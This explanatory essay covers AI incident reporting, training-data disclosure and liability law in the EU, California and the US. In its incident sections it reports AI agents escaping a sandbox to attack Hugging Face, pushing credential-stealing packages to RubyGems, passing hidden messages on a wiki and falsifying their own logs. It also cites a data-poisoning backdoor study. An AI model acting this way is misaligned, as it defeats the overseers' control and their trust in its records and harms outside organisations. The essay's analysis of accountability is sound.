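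California would have learned little from a report. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list other things an official would want to know, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

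OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, although it may not have been obliged to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from a legal think tank, points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind courts. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model chiefly responsible was never meant for release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

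In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a European Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. Other agents spent two months on a dormant German wiki, writing about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Researchers outside the company discovered the posts. OpenAI did report that incident, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the deadline.

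The authorities don't publish these reports, so the public has so far learned about them from spokespeople and hearings. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California may soon change the law. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans and asked for a wider definition of a reportable incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. LawAI proposes making developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt.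 This would be a clear improvement, because an engineer can see that an agent left its sandbox without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

### What incident databases count

Until official reports become public, anyone who wants an overview depends on databases built largely from news stories. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit since 2020, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors link each incident to published accounts. It passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) used it to count 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and classify news articles, and it records several hundred incidents and hazards in a typical month.

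These totals are a bad measure of how often AI fails. Suppose systems fail 10,000 times in each of two years, and journalists cover 1% of the failures in the first year and 2% in the second. The database would record 100 incidents and then 200, although the number of failures had not changed. Journalists also favour well-known companies and visible harm, such as crashes and deepfakes, and the database's editors find English-language stories more easily. A woman refused a tenancy because of another woman's eviction would almost certainly not appear.

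The databases are more useful as collections of examples. A company about to launch a tenant-scoring system could search for earlier cases of mistaken identity and test its system for the same error. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says the EU wants its scheme to align with the OECD's. If authorities ever release the official reports, that alignment would make it easier to add them to the news stories.

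### How aviation learns from near misses

Other dangerous industries have reported incidents for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names nuclear power, civil aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. Aviation is the most instructive because it has separate systems for near misses and crashes.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

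The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and puts a selection in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

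The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates plane crashes. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. It also gets the flight recorders, which the law requires airliners to carry.

| Feature | American aviation | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who report | Usually no penalty for an accidental violation | A report to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, but gives no immunity |
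| Near misses | NASA collects them from everyone | Mostly outside the legal definitions |
| Warnings to others at risk | Public database and safety alerts | California may not pass reports to other developers |
| Independent investigator | A public agency with legal powers | Outside researchers, if the company invites them |
| Recorder | Compulsory, and the crew can't rewrite it | Whatever logs the company kept |

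California's restriction on sharing can keep one AI developer from learning of another's failure, just as TWA didn't learn of United's. If a developer reports how its agents escaped their sandbox, the state can tell the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't authorise the state to warn a rival whose sandbox has the same flaw.

The Hugging Face attack also showed why the last two rows matter. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Mission Local, the two organisations examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Some of the roughly 1,200 agents involved had falsified parts of their own activity logs, and a log can support a reliable report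 only if the system it describes can't edit it.

The comparison with aviation has limits because AI failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash, and thousands of wrong scores can go undetected for years. Individual pilots also report their own mistakes, while AI laws rely mainly on reports from companies. SB 53 lets members of the public file reports too, but the state has to review only those from developers.

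### The strike on a school in Minab

Independent investigators are most needed when the organisation that used the system also controls the evidence. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

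Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The three explanations in the press would need different evidence. To show that the intelligence was outdated, an investigator would need the date and source of the information about the building. To show that someone ignored a warning, they would need the warning and the names of those who received it. Over-reliance on AI is the hardest to prove, because the investigator would need to know what the system recommended, what else the reviewers saw and how long they took. Without these records, outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed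 to the deaths.

The incident laws would not fill this gap. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Amodei's answer also shows that putting the duty on the developer is a weak approach, because a developer can't report what its customer doesn't let it see. In a case like this, the duty to report would have to fall on the military, and someone outside the chain of command would have to be able to check the records. Much of the evidence may be secret for good reasons, but an investigator with a security clearance could read it and publish the conclusions.

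### Do reports invite lawsuits?

Companies object that a compulsory report gives claimants and prosecutors a guide to what went wrong, which adds to the temptation that discovery already creates to test less and write less down. The objection has force, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to legal costs of *c*, while silence carries a probability *q* that the incident comes out anyway, followed by the same costs and a fine *F*. A company that cares only about money will report if

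*c* < *q*(*c* + *F*), or equivalently *F* > *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If the legal costs are $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine has to exceed $40 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Those fines would be enough only if discovery were very likely. At a 95% chance, the fine would have to exceed only about $530,000. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

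Lawmakers can also make reporting less risky for companies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts reports from its public-records law. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) describes how New York Governor Kathy Hochul tried to let companies qualify a report by explaining what was under their control and what was up to others. LawAI suggests that the EU could go as far as aviation does and protect those who report from sanctions.

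Regulators can reasonably exempt companies from fines in exchange for information that would otherwise stay hidden. But also shielding them from victims' claims would defeat the purpose, because the report might be the only way victims could learn that they had a claim. American accident law offers a good compromise. Litigants may not use the Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can still present the underlying facts. An AI law could likewise keep a company's written analysis out of court while leaving its logs open to discovery.

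Reporting requirements don't help if the company never notices the incident. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, a company has a reason to assess its risks less rigorously, so they want minimum requirements for the assessments. LawAI proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

### When a regulator demands the documents

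A regulator that suspects a problem can request information without waiting for a report. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

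The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need AI legislation to investigate AI companies. It can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and can demand documents and testimony before it accuses anyone. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

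The thresholds in the state laws don't limit the FTC, which can ask about an escape that hurt nobody. It can also ask for emails and test results that the short description required by SB 53 leaves out. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

But the FTC has to connect what it finds to consumer protection. A company might be committing deception if it told customers that its agents could not leave their test environment while knowing that they could. An attack on another business would be harder to bring under consumer protection law if it involved no misleading promise and no substantial harm to consumers. The FTC also generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so people affected by an incident may learn nothing unless it brings a case or announces a settlement.

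## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on?

Some wrongs happen while a developer is collecting the data to train a model. A log of the model's decisions won't reveal them, and nobody files an incident report about them. The evidence is in the record of where the training data came from, but the transparency index found that developers disclose little about that data.

Suppose a developer discloses only that it used Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. A novelist can't tell from this whether the developer copied her book. A blogger learns only that her posts may be in the data. Someone investigating a biased model can download the archive, but doesn't know which pages the developer kept.

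### Different claims need different records

A copyright owner has to show that the developer copied her work, and she may also need to know when, where and how. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved her rights, so her claim can depend on the date of the copy. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its main claim in a London case about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

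The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot on a publisher's articles infringes copyright. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) called the training questions hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed the questions anyway, but the Court won't rule on them if it follows his advice.

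A person who wants her personal data erased needs to know whether the developer still stores it and whether the model can still reveal it. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* says that the company's crawler collects freely available web pages and that these are one source of personal data, but it can't tell a particular person whether her page was collected. Even if she finds out through an access request, deleting the stored page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer would have to retrain the model or block the output.

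Sometimes a model's false claim about a person doesn't come from any document that could be deleted. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children, alongside correct details about his family. Deleting every document about him from the training data would not necessarily have prevented the model from inventing a crime.

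An investigator needs the training data, or a good sample of it, to trace a biased or dangerous output. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 known images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The researchers could do this only because the links were public. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and later released a cleaned version.

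An investigator also needs to know what the developer removed. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure laws miss the practices and reasoning that shape a dataset. For example, a developer might remove every page containing a word on a list of obscenities and lose many harmless pages about gay people's lives. The developer's list of sources would look the same with or without this filter.

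### Why testing the model is not enough

To test whether a model was trained on her book, an author could ask it to continue a passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. A model's failure to reproduce a book is therefore poor evidence that the developer didn't use it. A successful reproduction can also mislead, because a chatbot that searches the web may have fetched the text.

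A more sensitive method, called *membership inference*, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of a text. Training on a text makes its tokens slightly more probable. But a model can easily predict a standard legal disclaimer even if it never saw that particular copy, so good tests compare the model's probabilities with those of another model that never trained on the text.

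Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tried this under nearly ideal conditions. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated a late stage of the model's training with the chosen documents swapped in. They then compared the result with the institute's own version, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from those swaps.

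A test that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of those used once in training. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised that share to 31.4%. But these results relied on an exact comparison model that no outsider would have, and tests without any comparison model did little better than guessing.

Even with a 1% error rate, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when most documents are unused. Suppose a developer used 1,000 of 10,000 documents. The basic test would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 90, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

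A model can also learn to predict a text from similar ones. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on research papers, it also became better at predicting papers they had left out of training. This effect was larger than the average effect of training on a paper itself. A scientist might therefore think that a developer had used her article when it had used only her colleagues' work.

The method works much better for a whole collection. With 13 matched pairs and the exact comparison model, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had used the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they could compare the model only with an earlier published version, they would need 87 pairs. A newspaper with a large archive could gather enough articles, but it would also need similar texts that it knew the developer had not used.

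These figures come from a small model, and larger ones generally memorise more. Repetition also makes detection easier, and the test detected most papers once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. But the test needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it can never show where the developer got its copy.

### What the EU summary contains

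Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form it must follow. Providers must name their large public datasets, describe other sources and list the domain names from which they crawled the most content. Most companies must list the top 10% of domain names. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

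The form does not require providers to list individual works or give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. Open Future, a think tank that helped develop a more detailed proposal, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad size ranges. The top range for text is 10 trillion tokens or more. Grok 4.5 therefore falls into the same range as an open model with only three billion parameters, according to Maynard, who compares the filings on his website.

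The list of websites covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl, so a newspaper need not appear on it if the provider got the paper's articles from Common Crawl.

Two filings show how little a company may disclose. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

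| Information required | OpenAI, 2 September 2026 | Anthropic, 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from platforms such as GitHub |
| Most relevant websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" | Kinds of site, and "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" |
| Whether it licensed data from rights holders | Neither yes nor no, but "Other (see below)" | Yes |
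| Private datasets from other third parties | "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | "diverse domains and content types" |
| Other sources | Data made by the company and its vendors, for example with experienced professionals | "acquired physical texts" |

The form gives "example.com" as an example of a domain name, so ".com" is not a serious answer. A publisher reading either document would learn the crawler's name, which she needs to block it in future, but not whether the crawler had already copied her site.

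The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method, which scores up to 242 points of detail. The method also counts optional fields, so a low grade doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the GPT-6 Astra filing a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 filing a C and a D+. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+. A provider can evidently complete the form properly, though a public research project has fewer commercial secrets to protect.

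The duty has at least made companies publish summaries. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries, including some from each of those six companies, but it still listed 46 models without one. In August the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found that no provider named the specific websites it crawled.

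When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The office has also opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used a specific work, so an author can complain about a vague summary of training data and get a better one that still doesn't mention her book.

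### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers, a description that fits nearly every large developer.

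Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in late 2025 to stop the state enforcing AB 2013. xAI argues that the law is too vague and takes valuable trade secrets without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also argues that the law violates the company's right to free speech, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. He criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and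 had not published a decision by 28 November.

The trade-secret argument is weak against summaries as general as OpenAI's, because a competitor could hardly copy a dataset from them. It would be stronger against a law that required companies to disclose enough detail to help an author.

### Where Anthropic got its books

The largest payment so far over training data depended on facts that neither law requires a company to disclose. In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in California. They had evidence to start from because Anthropic had confirmed using the Pile, a public dataset that contained Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

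Discovery revealed that Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. It kept them in a permanent central library, even after deciding not to train on some of them. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately. He found that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, an exception to American copyright. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also lawful, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He ordered a trial on those copies and the damages.

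The judge then let authors sue as a group over the two larger collections. He left out Books3, partly because its poor records made the titles hard to identify. Knowing the dataset's name had helped the writers bring their case, but other authors couldn't join the group just because their books were in it.

Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 qualifying books. American law sets damages for wilful infringement at $750 to $150,000 per work, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic between $360 million and $72 billion. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

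The writers didn't claim that Claude had reproduced their books for users. This weakens the argument in *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, that the law can protect creators by regulating what models produce instead of what goes into them. Nobody could have discovered the pirate libraries by studying Claude's answers. An author also couldn't tell from the phrase "acquired physical texts" in Anthropic's later EU filing whether the company had bought and scanned her novel.

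### Letting authors demand the records

In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners get records without first filing a lawsuit. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would have to provide copies of the training material or records that identified it. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

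Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again in July 2025. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't act by then. The bill would remove the problem Derek Mobley faced with his first complaint against Workday, when he needed some facts before he could obtain more. But a developer could face a huge number of requests, because millions of people own the copyright to something online.

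In Britain, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make AI companies tell copyright owners which works they had used. The House of Commons rejected each version. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act required the government only to report on the issue, and the report it published in March 2026 did not create such a duty.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have reason to keep their training data private, because good data is expensive to find and clean, and a full list would help competitors. A list could also help attackers. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 documents planted in the training data could give models of different sizes a hidden trigger that made them produce gibberish. Someone who knew which small websites a developer used would have a better idea of where to plant such documents.

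The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, replies that large technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that shape the information it receives. That is a good reason for disclosure, but more detail isn't always more useful. An author, for example, needs to know whether a model was trained on her work, but she doesn't need a list of ten billion web pages. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare current rules to nutrition labels and argue that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

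Developers could show the full records to a regulator in confidence. This would protect their secrets, but it would help the author only if the regulator was willing to look for her book, and the AI Office isn't. A search tool could let her submit her text and find out directly whether it was in the training data, without revealing anything else. The European Commission already recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular website, but this is voluntary.

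The size of the training data is a poor reason for a company to refuse to search it. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their test documents, to make sure the documents were new to the model. If five university researchers could do this, a company that can afford to train a frontier model could too. Their search could have missed shorter or heavily reworded passages, so finding no match would not be conclusive.

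A competitor might try to map the dataset by submitting millions of texts to the search tool. The developer could prevent this by limiting searches and asking for evidence of ownership. An author would have to trust that the developer had included all its data, so a regulator should test the tool with documents it knows the developer used. The tool should also report the source and date of each copy. If it had answered only yes or no, Bartz could have learned that Anthropic had her novel, but not that it came from a pirate library.

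## Can a remedy work when the record is missing or withheld?

Bartz's lawyers could prove where Anthropic got its books because the company had kept the files and a court could order it to produce the evidence. If every remedy depended on information from the operator, a company could defeat any claim by keeping no records or refusing to hand them over. Some laws try to prevent this by putting companies at a legal disadvantage if they don't provide the information. People have also won using evidence from other sources.

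### When silence counts against the manufacturer

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers software, including AI systems. If a manufacturer fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

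In a hypothetical case, Jonas buys a robot lawnmower in March 2027. Its camera and AI software are supposed to stop it before it reaches a person, but in June it runs over his foot while he is asleep on the grass. The mower sent its camera images to the manufacturer, which won't tell him why the mower didn't stop.

Under Article 10, Jonas has to prove that the mower was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. His hospital records prove the injury, but only the manufacturer can see how the software interpreted the images. Article 9 lets him ask the court for that evidence once he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible. The hospital records and the manual's promise that the mower stops for people would probably be enough.

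The judge orders the manufacturer to hand over the log for that afternoon and the test results for that version of the software. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so Jonas may not get the source code. The judge can also keep trade secrets confidential, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as a million lines of sensor readings.

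| What the manufacturer does | What the court presumes | What Jonas still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over a log in which the software labels his foot as a branch | The causal link, if the injury is typical of this defect | The defect, which he can prove with the log |
| Withholds the log | The defect, and the causal link if the injury is typical of it | His injury |
| Hands over everything, but experts can't tell why the mower kept going | The defect, the causal link or both | That proof is excessively difficult, and that what he wants presumed is likely |
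| Never kept a log | Probably nothing on that ground alone | An obvious malfunction, a breach of safety law, or the conditions in the row above |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that Jonas had taped over the camera. It would need records to do that, so the rule gives it some reason to keep them.

But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company that never made a log can argue that it has nothing to disclose. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap. If a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, it breaches a safety rule, and the court presumes that it is defective. For many AI systems, the relevant rule would be the AI Act's logging duty, which the EU has delayed until at least December 2027.

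Jonas may not need the log. A mower that cuts someone's foot under ordinary circumstances has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, which is enough for a court to presume a defect. The directive therefore removes the need for the operator's information in accidents like this. It helps much less with failures that nobody can see from outside, because a claimant must show that her claim is plausible before she can get a disclosure order.

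EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), bringing the total to at least four of the 27. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Sweden's law is proposed to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament.

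The national laws may also differ in how much they help claimants. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption for complex cases easier to get. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

### The directive that might have helped Mara

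None of this would get Mara compensation for the lost flat. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Its preamble excludes discrimination and purely financial loss unless they accompany one of those harms. Someone whose AI agent wastes her savings has the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive also applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

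In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on *fault*, meaning that the company did something wrong, and it could have covered financial loss and discrimination where national law compensates them.

Mara could first have asked the software company how it matched her name to the eviction. If the company refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before she sued, as long as her claim was plausible and the system counted as high-risk. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that the breach led to her score of 41. She would still have had to prove that the score cost her the flat.

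The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The main loss was the right to seek evidence before suing, which would have helped people decide whether they had a case. The rights to an explanation in data-protection law and the AI Act partly fill the gap. Grozdanovski (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Liège, examined how both apply to rejected job applicants. He concludes that the AI Act's Article 86 may be easier to use than the GDPR's Article 22, but that neither guarantees automatic disclosure.

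*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act relies mainly on duties and fines. It can't replace a liability law because it gives an injured person no right to compensation.

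The dispute now extends to unreleased AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, says lawmakers are concerned about experiments that harm outsiders. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates people but not companies.

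### Lost records in American courts

American courts can draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has made this difficult for electronic records since 2015. The rule allows a remedy only if a party had a duty to keep the records for a current or expected lawsuit, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and the other side can't replace them from another source. Even then, a judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable only if the party intended to keep them out of the lawsuit. If the party was careless, the judge can only repair the harm, for example by letting the jury hear about the loss.

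Google met this threshold in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over its app store. Google employees used an internal chat system that deleted many messages after 24 hours, and Google let them decide which chats to save. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep this evidence out of the case. The jury could assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and it found for Epic that December. The newspapers suing OpenAI want a similar inference about the company's logs.

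The high threshold is defensible. If a company could lose a lawsuit because it was careless with records, it would have reason to keep every message and user conversation indefinitely, which is expensive and bad for privacy. But proving intent usually takes internal emails or testimony, so the claimant needs more information from the same company that lost the original records.

Adverse inference would rarely help someone like Mara, because a letting agency seldom has reason to expect a lawsuit from a rejected applicant. Her best protection would be to write to the agency promptly, warning that she may sue and asking it to preserve her file. Deleting the file after that would look much worse, but she can only write if she suspects something in time.

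### Liability without fault

Under *strict liability*, a company has to pay for certain harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A person who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it escapes and bites someone, however good the cage was. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, which are also subject to strict liability.

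Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT would need much less information if the company were liable whether or not it had been careless. They would no longer need emails showing what its staff knew, but they would still need the conversations to show that ChatGPT caused the harm.

Even complete records might leave it uncertain whether a false score caused Mara to lose the flat. Suppose strict liability covered false tenant scores, and ten other applicants had passed the agency's threshold. If the agency chose at random among those who passed, a correct score would have given her one chance in eleven of getting the flat. French courts can compensate a lost chance, so she could receive about €455 for a €5,000 loss. A court that required her to prove she would probably have got the flat would award nothing. Under either rule, she would need to know how many others had passed, and the agency has that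 information.

### The Post Office's computer

The British Post Office scandal shows what happens when the law presumes in the operator's favour. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now known as Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran many of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make it up, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

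Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it was cumbersome for ordinary records, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A subpostmaster therefore had to cast doubt on Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults.

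Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was charged with stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's problems but didn't get what they needed. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The presumption can convict innocent people even if the computer is very accurate. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software gets 99.99% of the balances right but reports a false shortfall in the rest. That produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal from another 12 branches a year, half of the shortfalls are false. These figures are invented, but they show why a court should ask how often a system's errors look like the crime, as well as how often the system is right.

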